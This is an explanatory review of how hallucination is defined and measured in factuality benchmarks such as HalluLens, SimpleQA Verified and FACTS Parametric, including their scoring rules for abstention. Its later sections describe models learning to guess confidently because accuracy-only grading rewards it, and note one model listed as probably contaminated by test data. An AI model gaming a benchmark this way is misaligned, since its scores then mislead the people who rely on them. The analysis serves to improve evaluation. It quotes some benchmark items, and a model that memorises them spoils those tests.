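# Hallucination and Internal versus External Knowledge in Factuality Benchmarks for Language Models

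## What counts as hallucination, and where a model's knowledge comes from

A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word. People use these models to look things up, and some of the answers are fluent and specific but baseless, which is usually called hallucination. Researchers measure hallucination with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. They use very similar benchmarks to measure factuality, which is how well answers agree with established facts about the world. Researchers disagree about whether hallucination and factual error are the same thing, and this matters in practice because the same answer can pass one test and fail another.

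### Internal and external knowledge

Most of what a model can state comes from pre-training. The developer runs an enormous body of text, the training data, through the model and adjusts its internal numbers, the weights, so that it predicts the next word better. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes pre-training as the stage in which a model acquires grammar, facts about the world and reasoning ability. The finished model contains no list of facts that anyone could consult. Its internal knowledge, which many papers call "parametric knowledge", is what it can state from its weights alone.

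A model's training data ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff, and its weights don't change unless the developer trains it again, so its internal knowledge becomes outdated. It also lacks some facts from before the cutoff, because models retain common facts better than rare ones. Huang and colleagues give an example of each problem. A model asked about the 2024 US presidential election wrongly describes Michelle Obama as a candidate, and a model asked what causes the inherited disease phenylketonuria names the wrong gene.

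External knowledge is information the model receives when it answers. A user may paste in a contract. A program may search a collection of documents and put the best-matching passages before the question, which is called retrieval. The model may also run web searches itself. None of this changes the model's weights. When a model answers correctly with a document in its input, one cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from the document or from memory. A closed-book test provides no documents or tools, so the model can draw only on internal knowledge.

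A model can also abstain, meaning it declines to answer or says it does not know. Some papers call this refusal. Few teams can read thousands of free-text answers by hand, so many use a judge model, a second language model that classifies each answer, usually against a reference. Judge models also make mistakes: *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, found that its judge model was right about 95.6% of the time on correctness and 96.7% on abstention.

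### Three references for one answer

A grader has to compare an answer with the model's training data, the text supplied with the question, or the world as reliable sources describe it.

Most early text-generation systems worked from a source, such as an article to summarise or a sentence to translate. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) therefore defined hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary says 2021. An extrinsic hallucination is a statement that the source neither supports nor contradicts. In the survey's example, a summary adds that China has already started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't mention. That statement may well be true, and Ji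 and colleagues note that such additions can be useful background. They treated factuality as separate from faithfulness to the source.

This scheme is hard to apply when there is no source text, as when a chatbot is given only a question. Some researchers instead judge the answer against facts about the world. Bang and colleagues judge it against the training data. Three of them (Ziwei Ji, Yejin Bang and Pascale Fung) had also worked on the 2022 survey.

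### The HalluLens taxonomy

Bang and colleagues (April 2025) keep the terms intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination but redefine the second. An intrinsic hallucination is still output inconsistent with the input. An extrinsic hallucination is now output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the input neither supports nor refutes. They treat factuality as separate from hallucination. They argue that checking factuality requires an outside authority on what is true, and that people may disagree about who that is, whereas the material a model had access to is, at least in principle, definite.

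Bang and colleagues give the example of a model with a training cutoff of September 2023 that is asked when the latest Summer Olympics took place. It answers with the Tokyo Games of 2021, but when they wrote the paper, in December 2024, the correct answer was the Paris Games of 2024. The model's answer is false but agrees with its training data, so they count it as a factuality failure and not a hallucination.

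In the extrinsic example, a user asks about Storyhouse, a nonexistent bookshop in Hong Kong. The model replies that the shop is known for its unique collections of novels, a claim with no basis in the training data. The intrinsic example is again about the Olympics, but this time the prompt includes a document that places the most recent Summer Games in Cape Town. The user asks where the 2024 Games took place according to that document, and the model answers Paris. This answer is true, but it is still a hallucination because the question was about the document.

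The best reason to draw the lines here is that the errors need different fixes. The model that answered Tokyo needs newer information, which retrieval can provide. The model that described Storyhouse should have abstained, and recent news would not have helped it. Abstaining prevents invented content but does not add knowledge.

### Rival definitions

Many researchers use "hallucination" more broadly. Huang and colleagues divide it into factuality hallucination, which is output that conflicts with real-world facts or that nobody can verify, and faithfulness hallucination, which is output that departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context or its own logic. One of their examples is the claim that Thomas Edison invented the light bulb. Edison improved existing designs, but a model will repeat the misconception if it is frequent in the training data. Huang and colleagues call this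 a hallucination, but it isn't one under the training-data standard, because the model has accurately recalled the false claim from its training data.

In *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, the journal version of a survey first posted in 2023, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish hallucinations that conflict with the user's input, with the model's own earlier output, or with established world knowledge. They put all unverifiable content in the last category to keep the rule clear, but acknowledge that others disagree, because an idea for a research paper is also unverifiable and is hardly a fault. They class an unhelpful "I don't know" as a separate problem, under-informativeness.

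One argument for the broad usage is that a reader misled about the light bulb is no better off if the model learned the error from its training data. Another is that anyone with a good encyclopedia can check the claim. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, a survey from February 2026, still lists conflict with world knowledge as "factuality hallucination" and calls the rest "faithfulness hallucination". Other recent work has moved to the narrower scheme. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) adopts it, arguing that the older division confuses where an error comes from with how a grader detects it, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) uses it to reclassify existing benchmarks.

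Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, a proposal first posted in December 2025, try to dissolve the quarrel. Every definition, they argue, fixes the same settings, usually without stating them. There is a reference world $W$, which is whatever the grader treats as true. There is a view $V$, the part of that world the model can see. And there is a conflict policy $P$, which determines which source wins when two disagree. The grader breaks an answer $y$ into its separate claims $C(y)$, and a truth function $T$ marks each claim as true, false or unknown. The answer $y$ to an input $x$ then contains a hallucination exactly when

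$$\exists\, c \in C(y):\; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}.$$

A response counts as a hallucination if it makes at least one claim that is false in the reference world. Claims whose truth is unknown do not count. In the paper's opening example, a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where Holmes lives replies that he is fictional and has no real address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if it is the real world.

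Most earlier definitions are special cases of this formula, though not all of them fit neatly. In the Storyhouse example, if the reference world merely lacks a bookshop of that name, claims about its stock are classed as unknown, and the formula does not count them as hallucinations unless the test-builder adds a rule that whatever is absent is false. Zhang and colleagues would count the same claims as hallucinations without that rule. Liu and colleagues admit that someone must still decide how to extract claims, that open-ended questions have no complete reference world, and that conflict policies can be subjective. Their proposal works well as a checklist, but it gives no basis for choosing a reference world.

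The newest rival definition, from Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, counts a wrong answer as a hallucination only if it expresses no doubt, so a wrong answer that opens with "I am not sure but maybe" is excluded. The researchers audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and 4 reported that their own work had done so. Benchmark designers can add the requirement of confidence to any of the three references.

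Combining two of the Olympic examples shows how far the verdicts diverge. Suppose the model with the September 2023 cutoff receives the Cape Town document, and the user asks where, according to the document, the most recent Summer Olympics took place. The model answers "Tokyo".

| Reference | What it contains | Verdict on "Tokyo" | Is it a hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | Paris, 2024 | False | Yes for Huang and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues; for Bang and colleagues, a factuality failure only |
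| The training data | Tokyo, 2021 | Consistent | No extrinsic hallucination for Bang and colleagues |
| The supplied text | Cape Town | Contradicts it | Yes for all three groups; Bang and colleagues call it intrinsic |

If the model had answered "Paris", its answer would have been true but unfaithful to the document. "Cape Town" is false but counts as correct on a test of faithfulness to the document.

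### Why TruthfulQA moved to the other column

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. For example, when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, GPT-3 replied that you may develop arthritis. The questions target what Lin and colleagues call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers with high likelihood on the training distribution. A model makes these errors because it has learned its training text well. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

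Surveys often list TruthfulQA as a hallucination benchmark. Bang and colleagues disagree because the errors it targets agree with the training data, and they don't count an answer as a hallucination if any part of that data supports it. For example, many web pages repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. Bang and colleagues add that many of the questions have answers that change over time. For both reasons, they conclude that TruthfulQA tests factuality rather than hallucination.

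The conclusion follows from the definition, at least for the test as a whole, but it may not hold for every error. Lin and colleagues obtained 437 of their questions by trying candidates on GPT-3 and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. They acknowledge that a model may get some of the remaining questions wrong because of odd wording rather than a myth it learned. Such a false answer may have no support in the training data, so it could be a hallucination even by the strict standard.

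Bang and colleagues also doubt that TruthfulQA measures factuality well. They examined Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct under the multiple-choice scoring that most papers use and found more than 200 items, about a quarter of the test, where the model was marked wrong but could have been factually correct. Some reference answers had become outdated. For example, the answer that recreational cannabis is illegal in all Asian countries was inaccurate while Thailand had temporarily decriminalised it.

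### Checking against data that outsiders cannot read

The main objection to the training-data standard is that nobody outside the company can inspect most models' training data. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by first judging errors against real-world facts or the supplied text, and only then trying to trace them to the training data. In a Type A error, the training data contained the correct fact. In a Type B error, it contained an incorrect fact, or a fact that the model took out of context. In a Type C error, it contained none of these.

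In one case study, Ravichander and colleagues examined software packages that models had made up while writing code. Of the eight models, only OLMo had public training data. For the Llama models, they searched C4, a public web corpus, as a likely source, and for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 they searched OpenWebText, another public web corpus. They found 28 of OLMo's 73 invented package names in its actual training data, and 21 of Llama-3-70B's 29 in C4. The Llama figure relies on a guess about what the model trained on, and they list undisclosed training data as a limit on the accuracy of their tracing.

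Full disclosure of the training data would not settle every case either. Ravichander and colleagues traced the matching names to local modules in somebody's project, deprecated packages, and classes or functions that belonged to other packages. Under a rule that counts support from any part of the training data, it is unclear whether such matches support the claim that a package of that name exists.

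Researchers usually answer the objection by using Wikipedia as a proxy for the training data. Bang and colleagues assume that most advanced models were trained on it. They draw their short-answer and long-form questions from its pages and grade answers against those pages rather than a web search. To test models on information that is surely absent from the training data, they invent entities such as Storyhouse.

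Wikipedia is an imperfect substitute for the training data. The model has very probably trained on any fact that is in Wikipedia, but an answer that contradicts Wikipedia may still match some other page in the training data. The test then counts that answer as a hallucination, although it isn't one under the definition.

Hallucination and factuality benchmarks may well both check answers against Wikipedia. Bang and colleagues report that SimpleQA, a short-question factuality benchmark, takes about 80% of its material from Wikipedia and ranks models much as their own short-answer test does. They would accept a factuality benchmark as a hallucination benchmark if its questions stay within the training data and its scoring tracks abstention. They exclude benchmarks that rely on search engines or the latest news, such as FreshQA. In practice, a closed-book hallucination test differs from a factuality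 test mainly in which questions it includes and how it scores abstention.

### The choices a test-builder faces

Liu and colleagues ask benchmark designers to state their reference world, the model's view of it and the conflict policy. For someone who is building a test of internal or external knowledge, that request turns into a series of decisions:

1. Which reference to grade against, and which source will represent it.
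2. Which questions to ask from memory, so that they are hard enough to separate models and still have one settled answer.
3. How to score an abstention beside a wrong answer. Published rates differ even in what they divide by: the AA hallucination rate, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, abstentions included.
4. How to tell a fact that the model never acquired from one that it fails to recall.
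5. When the model has a document, how much of the answer the document must support.
6. Which source should prevail when the document contradicts the model's memory.
7. Whether the model may search the web, and how to keep scores comparable while the web changes.
8. Which of the resulting scores to compare across models, and on what date.

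## Writing questions that must be answered from memory

The questions in closed-book tests are often easy to answer with a search engine. In *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models without tools on 1,000 short factual questions. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 55.3% correctly. The paper reports near-perfect performance with tools. A score on these questions therefore measures internal knowledge only if the model had no tools.

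Switching off a model's tools is easy, but writing questions that test its memory takes more care. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a recent set of such questions, FACTS Parametric, which Google released in December 2025 alongside tests of search, supplied documents and images. Many of its 2,104 questions read like search queries, such as "kevin abstract hometown" and "triphosgene boiling point (°C)".

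### Choosing facts the model has probably seen

A wrong answer can show how well a model remembers its training data only if the fact appeared in that data. Cheng and colleagues reasoned that Wikipedia is probably a large part of every developer's training data, so they required a Wikipedia page to support every answer. Bang and colleagues made the same assumption and drew the questions for PreciseWikiQA, the short-answer part of HalluLens, from 44,754 Wikipedia pages marked as good quality.

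Neither team checked this assumption against training data. It is more likely to hold for Wikipedia as a whole than for a single sentence on an obscure page, which a developer may have filtered out or the model may have processed only once or twice.

SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in November 2024, has a looser rule. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) asked paid question writers for a link to a web page supporting each answer, and required each question to be answerable as of 31 December 2023. About a fifth of the 4,326 questions have no Wikipedia page among their sources. In revising the set, Haas and colleagues removed 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages had used robots.txt, a file of instructions for web crawlers, to control AI companies' use of their content. Haas and colleagues wanted to respect the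 publishers' choices, and noted that some niche facts may appear on very few sites. Removing these questions probably also made the test fairer, since a fact that appears only on sites closed to AI crawlers may be missing from the training data.

### Controlling how obscure the facts are

Choosing famous or obscure subjects can make almost any model look good or bad. Cheng and colleagues started with questions that had interested many users. Popular questions tend to be easy, so the researchers took the least frequent topics from that pool. A language model then screened the questions. Each had to ask for a single fact with one short, unambiguous answer, and the fact had to be either permanent or tied to a date in the question.

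These rules are hard to enforce. The answer to one published question, "cristian mijares record", is a boxer's tally of wins, losses and draws. The question gives no date, so the answer becomes wrong if he fights again.

Bang and colleagues control obscurity more directly. They rank Wikipedia pages by harmonic centrality, a measure of how easily a reader could reach a page by following links from other pages. For a page $x$ it is

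$$H(x) = \sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{d(y,x)},$$

where $d(y,x)$ is the smallest number of links leading from page $y$ to page $x$. They use this as a stand-in for how often a page's content appears in training data. They sort the pages into ten bins by centrality and draw 500 pages at random from each, which gives 5,000 questions. For each page, a program picks a section at random and a language model writes a question that the section can answer. The model then answers the question from that section in a separate step, and the program discards the question if the answer is longer than ten words.

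The published results are from April 2025 and cover models that are now old:

| Model | Abstained (% of questions) | Error rate on attempts (%) | Correct (% of questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 45.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 20.0 | 50.2 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 56.8 | 26.8 | 31.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 56.2 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.9 | 85.2 | 12.7 |

The last column follows from the other two. If a model abstains on a share $r$ of the questions and gets a share $e$ of its attempts wrong, it answers $(1-r)(1-e)$ of the questions correctly. Llama-3.1-405B was right far more often than GPT-4o when it answered, but it answered fewer than half of the questions. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet made more errors on the obscure pages. The error rate of Llama-3.1-405B stayed fairly constant across bins, and the share of questions it answered correctly rose as the pages became better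 known.

### Filtering for difficulty

Even obscure questions may be too easy for the strongest models, and a test cannot rank models that all score 95%. Most benchmark developers therefore use adversarial filtering, keeping only the questions that chosen models got wrong.

For FACTS Parametric, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted an answer to every question using web search. Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if a Wikipedia page among the search results supported the draft. The team then had five open-weight models answer the remaining questions without search, and kept only those that all five got wrong. SimpleQA's filter was milder. Question writers saw four responses from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question if at least one response was wrong.

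After filtering, a score measures how often a model correctly answers questions that the filter models got wrong, rather than what share of some natural set of facts it knows. The score therefore depends on how much the model's knowledge overlaps with that of the filter models, so two models that know equally many facts can score differently. Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 candidate facts, and a filter model knows 50. The filter removes the questions about those 50 facts. If the first model knows 45 of the removed facts, it can answer only 15 of the 50 remaining questions and scores 30%. If the second knows 30 of the removed facts, it can answer 30 of the remaining questions and scores 60%.

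Cheng and colleagues used open-weight models to keep the filter separate from the proprietary models they planned to rank. This removes the most direct bias, but the test cannot fairly compare the five filter models with any others, because those five would score at or near zero by construction. Models trained on similar data may also be at some disadvantage.

Wei and colleagues worried that their questions might be hard only for OpenAI's models, so they also tested Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% correctly and GPT-4o 38.2%, which they took as a sign that the test is hard in general. The comparison supports this conclusion but does not rule out a bias against OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 35% of the questions and got 44.5% of those it attempted right, against 38.0% for GPT-4o. This pattern could arise because the question filter was harder on GPT-4 models,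 or because Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers only when it has a good chance of being right.

SimpleQA Verified, the revised version, provides somewhat better evidence. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on the revised test than on the original. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points. These were the only statistically significant drops among the 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant, and o4-mini gained 2.9. The revision also changed the mix of topics, so the filtering may not explain all of the drops. Still, anyone comparing a model used for filtering, or its close relatives, with other models should expect a gap of this size.

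### Checking the answer key

Adversarial filtering also tends to select questions with wrong reference answers, because it counts a model that gives the correct answer as having failed and keeps the question. FACTS Parametric may have this problem because its filter compared the five models' answers with Gemini's draft answers before anyone had checked the drafts.

Human checking therefore has to come after the filter, as it does in FACTS Parametric. Three annotators independently examined every question and answer. They searched the web for evidence instead of relying on the page supplied, and marked the answer inaccurate if reliable sources contradicted it, if they found no support, or if sources disagreed. They also had to find a Wikipedia page that confirmed the fact. When a small correction could fix a question, an annotator proposed it and another person decided whether to accept it.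 If the correction changed the answer, one or more of the five models may have been right after all, so the final set may be slightly easier than the filter implies.

For SimpleQA, a second person answered each question without seeing the first person's answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two agreed. They then gave 1,000 of these questions to a third person. The judge model marked 56 of that person's answers wrong. On inspection, 15 of them were right, and 13 were the third person's own mistakes, such as giving only the year when the question asked for month and year. The remaining 28 reflected faults in the questions, so Wei and colleagues estimated the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. One question asked for the distance between cities without specifying whether by road or by air. For another, two reputable sites gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement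 from the US Naval Reserve.

That estimate looks low compared with what Haas and colleagues found a year later. They had already cut the set to 1,218 questions when they checked for conflicting sources, and they removed 145 of these (12%) because the question was ambiguous or the sources disagreed. The two figures are not directly comparable. Some of the 145 may have had a defensible answer, and the revision had already favoured questions that three models got wrong, which are more likely to have faulty reference answers.

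### From SimpleQA to SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues at Google revised SimpleQA because some of its answers were wrong and its questions were repetitive. It had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, so a model that knew those dates could gain almost three percentage points. About a third of all answers were dates. The researchers cut the set by more than three-quarters and measured Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each step.

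They measured this with the F1 score that SimpleQA uses. If $a$ is the share of all questions answered correctly and $c$ is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2ac}{a+c}.$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro attempts almost every question, so its F1 score is close to its plain accuracy.

| Step | Questions left | F1 of Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
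| Allow one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' crawling choices | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve or remove conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Give numeric answers an accepted range | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all filter models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The accepted ranges fixed a flaw in SimpleQA's grading, where the judge model was instructed to require a match to the last significant figure. For example, one question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018. The reference answer is 2,111,578, and the judge model marked 2,111,532 as incorrect. The revised key accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157, which is generous for a question that asks for an exact number. Small counts still need an exact match.

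By the second-to-last step, cleaning the test had raised Gemini's score by more than three points without any change in the model. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 easy questions to leave developers room for improvement, and the score fell back to about where it began. The drop is roughly what one would expect if Gemini had answered all 73 correctly. The reported score of about 55% therefore depends on the step at which they stopped revising the test, and only comparisons on the same version are very informative.

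### Guarding against leakage

Once a test is public, its questions and answers can end up in the training data of later models, which may then repeat the answers without knowing the subject any better. To guard against this, Cheng and colleagues published half of FACTS Parametric, 1,052 questions, and kept the other half private. Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science competitions, runs every evaluation, and a model's score is the average over the two halves.

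Bang and colleagues instead generate a new set of PreciseWikiQA questions for each evaluation. A developer can still train a model harder on Wikipedia, but that would give it the knowledge the test is meant to measure. Scores varied little between versions, with an average standard deviation below 1.01% over three runs. But nobody can check 5,000 new answers by hand every time. In a subset the team inspected, 97.2% of the generated answers were correct, which implies about 140 wrong answers in a full set.

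SimpleQA Verified has neither defence. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*, a page documenting the research group's own runs of the test, lists one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct, as probably contaminated.

### Scores on SimpleQA Verified

Scores on the revised test have risen quickly, though unevenly. Each figure below is the share of all questions answered correctly:

| Model | Correct (%) | Source and date |
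|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | Haas and colleagues, September 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | Haas and colleagues, September 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | Haas and colleagues, September 2025 |

By December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) was reporting 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the latter slightly below that model's earlier result. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report published in June by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has the newest scores: 75.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 57.9% for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 46.2% for Claude Opus 4.6, 45.3% for GPT-5.4, 38.1% for GLM-5.1 and 36.9% for Kimi K2.6. Google built the revised test, but a Google model also ranks first in a competitor's table, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had already led on OpenAI's original questions.

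These percentages depend on both what a model's weights contain and how much it reasons before it answers. DeepSeek ran V4-Pro with the same weights at three reasoning settings, and it scored 45.0% with no reasoning, 46.2% at the high setting and 57.9% at the maximum. The smaller V4-Flash rose from 23.1% to 34.1%. A comparison between models should therefore state the reasoning setting as well as the date.

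Scores also depend on a model's willingness to guess. When Epoch AI asked the questions without added instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, against 2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In August 2026, Epoch AI added an instruction that begins "This is a guessing game, not a test" and asks for a single best guess, and it retired all its older scores. Among the models it retested, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. The new scores better reflect what models can recall, but they no longer show whether a model would admit ignorance when not told to guess.

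### Breadth, depth and longer answers

People often ask models for a paragraph, but a question with a one-word answer tests only a single fact. For LongWiki, the long-form part of HalluLens, Bang and colleagues generate 250 prompts from the better-known half of their Wikipedia pages, because models would decline too many prompts about obscure ones. A language model splits each response into separate claims. One sentence about the Japanese Empress's flag, for instance, yields claims about its chrysanthemum design, its colour and its shape. A program finds the five most relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and a judge model decides whether they support it. In April 2025, the judge found support for an average of 71.0% of the claims in GPT-4o's responses and 56.9% of those in Llama-3.1-405B's. Some of the other claims may have been true, or supported by a passage that the program failed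 to find.

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) aims to separate two ways in which a longer answer can fail. It treats not knowing what the subject is as a lack of breadth, and knowing the subject but getting the details wrong as a lack of depth. The questions come from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as links between about 118 million entities. A program picks an entity at random, favouring the less common types, and selects three facts about it. It then asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes those facts, such as Robin Williams's occupation, place of birth and children.

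The grading has two stages. First, a program compares the response with the entity's Wikipedia description, giving 70% of the weight to similarity of meaning and 30% to shared words. A response that falls below a threshold counts as a breadth failure. If it passes, a second program checks the three facts. The two rates are

$$\text{breadth rate} = \frac{\text{responses that fail the first stage}}{\text{all responses} - \text{abstentions}}, \qquad \text{depth rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect facts}}{\text{maximum attainable score}}.$$

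Robertson and colleagues tested 25 models. The breadth rate averaged 54.75% among models with 8 to 32 billion parameters and 11.91% among the larger proprietary models. The drop in the depth rate was much smaller, about 25 percentage points. GPT-5 had a breadth rate of 8.2% and a depth rate of 23.9%. So larger models usually recognise the subject but still get details wrong. About 40% of the stronger models' responses contained exactly one incorrect fact, which is hard for a reader to notice because the rest of the response is correct.

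However, the depth rate treats omitted facts as incorrect, even though an omission is not a hallucination under any of the usual definitions. The first stage is also fairly crude, agreeing with human judgement 79% of the time, compared with 88% for the fact check.

Random selection creates a further problem, since one run may happen to contain more famous entities than another. Robertson and colleagues correct for this by estimating the difficulty of each question as

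$$Q_d = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha (Q_{\text{avg}} - EP_{\text{norm}})}}.$$

Here $Q_{\text{avg}}$ is the average complexity of the three facts, $EP_{\text{norm}}$ is the entity's popularity on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\alpha$ sets how sharply difficulty rises. Popularity combines figures such as page views, links and the length of the Wikipedia article. The difficulty is 0.5 when complexity and popularity are equal, and it increases as the entity becomes more obscure. A model's accuracy is then multiplied by the difficulty of its questions relative to the average. The complexity weights are based on models' scores on each kind of fact, so this scale, like an adversarial filter, depends partly on the models used to set it.

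GPT-5 had the highest weighted accuracy, at 65.6%. An abstention scores one point out of three, so a model that declined every question would get a third of the points before the difficulty adjustment. Six of the 25 models had a weighted accuracy below one third.

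## Scoring wrong answers apart from admitted ignorance

SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric, unlike KGHaluBench, award nothing when a model admits that it doesn't know, and some other tests subtract points for a wrong answer. These scoring rules can determine which of two models ranks higher, even when nobody disputes how any answer was graded.

### Six measures from four counts

Suppose a judge model sorts the answers to $n$ questions into four groups: $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct, $i$ incorrect and $a$ abstentions, so that $n = c + p + i + a$. (The letters now stand for counts, whereas $a$ and $c$ in the earlier F1 formula were shares.) SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric have no partly correct grade, so for them $p = 0$. Three common measures deal with correct answers:

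$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{n}, \qquad \text{attempted accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2c}{n + (c+p+i)}.$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, which simplifies to the fraction above. The other measures bring in wrong answers:

$$\text{error rate on attempts} = \frac{i}{c+p+i}, \qquad \text{AA hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a},$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index} = 100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{n}.$$

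A model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has an accuracy of 60%, an attempted accuracy of 75% and an F1 score of 67%. Its error rate on attempts is 25%, its AA hallucination rate is 50%, and its Omniscience Index is 40. A news report could truthfully say the model is wrong 20%, 25% or 50% of the time, depending on whether the denominator is all questions, the questions it attempted, or the questions it did not answer correctly.

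Someone who has just received an answer needs the error rate on attempts, which is the chance that a given answer is wrong. The AA hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right and measures how often the model gave a wrong answer to the rest instead of declining.

### How the two error rates reverse a ranking

Cheng and colleagues use accuracy as the main measure for FACTS Parametric, but they also report a hedging rate, the share of questions on which a model abstained. In December 2025 it ranged from 1.4% for Gemini 3 Pro to 67.6% for GPT-5 mini. The four Claude models abstained on 14.0% to 45.1% of the questions, and the three Gemini models on 5.1% or less.

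Cheng and colleagues do not report wrong answers separately, so the "Wrong" column in the table below is what remains after subtracting correct answers and abstentions. The three columns to its right are calculated from it, and Cheng and colleagues do not publish those either. The remainder slightly overstates the errors, because their judge model could also mark an answer "unknown" when it was unsure whether the answer matched the reference.

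| Model | Correct (%) | Abstained (%) | F1 | Wrong (%) | Error rate on attempts (%) | AA-style rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 1.4 | 77.0 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 94.1 | 54.2 |
| o3 | 57.0 | 1.9 | 57.6 | 41.1 | 41.9 | 95.6 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 | 31.0 | 35.8 | 70.0 | 24.7 |
| o4-mini | 20.4 | 10.5 | 21.6 | 69.1 | 77.2 | 86.8 | −48.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.6 | 24.2 | 16.4 | 50.6 | 19.5 | −0.4 |

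Of the five models, Gemini 3 Pro has the lowest error rate on attempted questions, and GPT-5 mini's is more than twice as high. The order reverses on the AA-style rate, which is about 20% for GPT-5 mini and about 94% for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro failed to answer correctly on fewer than a quarter of the questions, but it hardly ever abstained, so nearly all of those failures were wrong answers. GPT-5 mini declined to answer two-thirds of the questions and got about half of the rest wrong. Gemini 3 Pro is therefore the better choice here for anyone who wants answers they can trust, even though its AA-style rate is much higher.

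Accuracy and F1 can also rank models differently. OpenAI's o3 has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5, 57.0% against 55.7%, though each figure has a margin of about two points. GPT-5 has the higher F1 score, 59.7 against 57.6, because it abstained more often and was right more often when it answered. GPT-5 could have matched o3's accuracy by guessing on the questions it declined and getting only about one in ten right.

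### Why grading on accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues explain hallucination mainly by this incentive. They argue that pre-training produces some false statements even when the training text has no errors, because arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance in such cases. But developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks, and nearly all of the popular benchmarks the paper reviewed give an abstention the same zero as a wrong answer. A model that guesses when unsure will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains.

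Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to tell the model the price. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$ points. If the model's chance of being right is $q$, the expected score from answering is

$$q - (1-q)\lambda,$$

which is greater than zero when $q > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence threshold $t$, the test-builder sets $t = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and solves for the penalty:

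$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 to 75%, and a penalty of 9 to 90%. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so any guess with some chance of being right raises the expected score. Kalai and colleagues want each question's instructions to state the threshold, so that a model can use it to decide whether to answer, and models that differ in how readily they guess are scored by the same rule.

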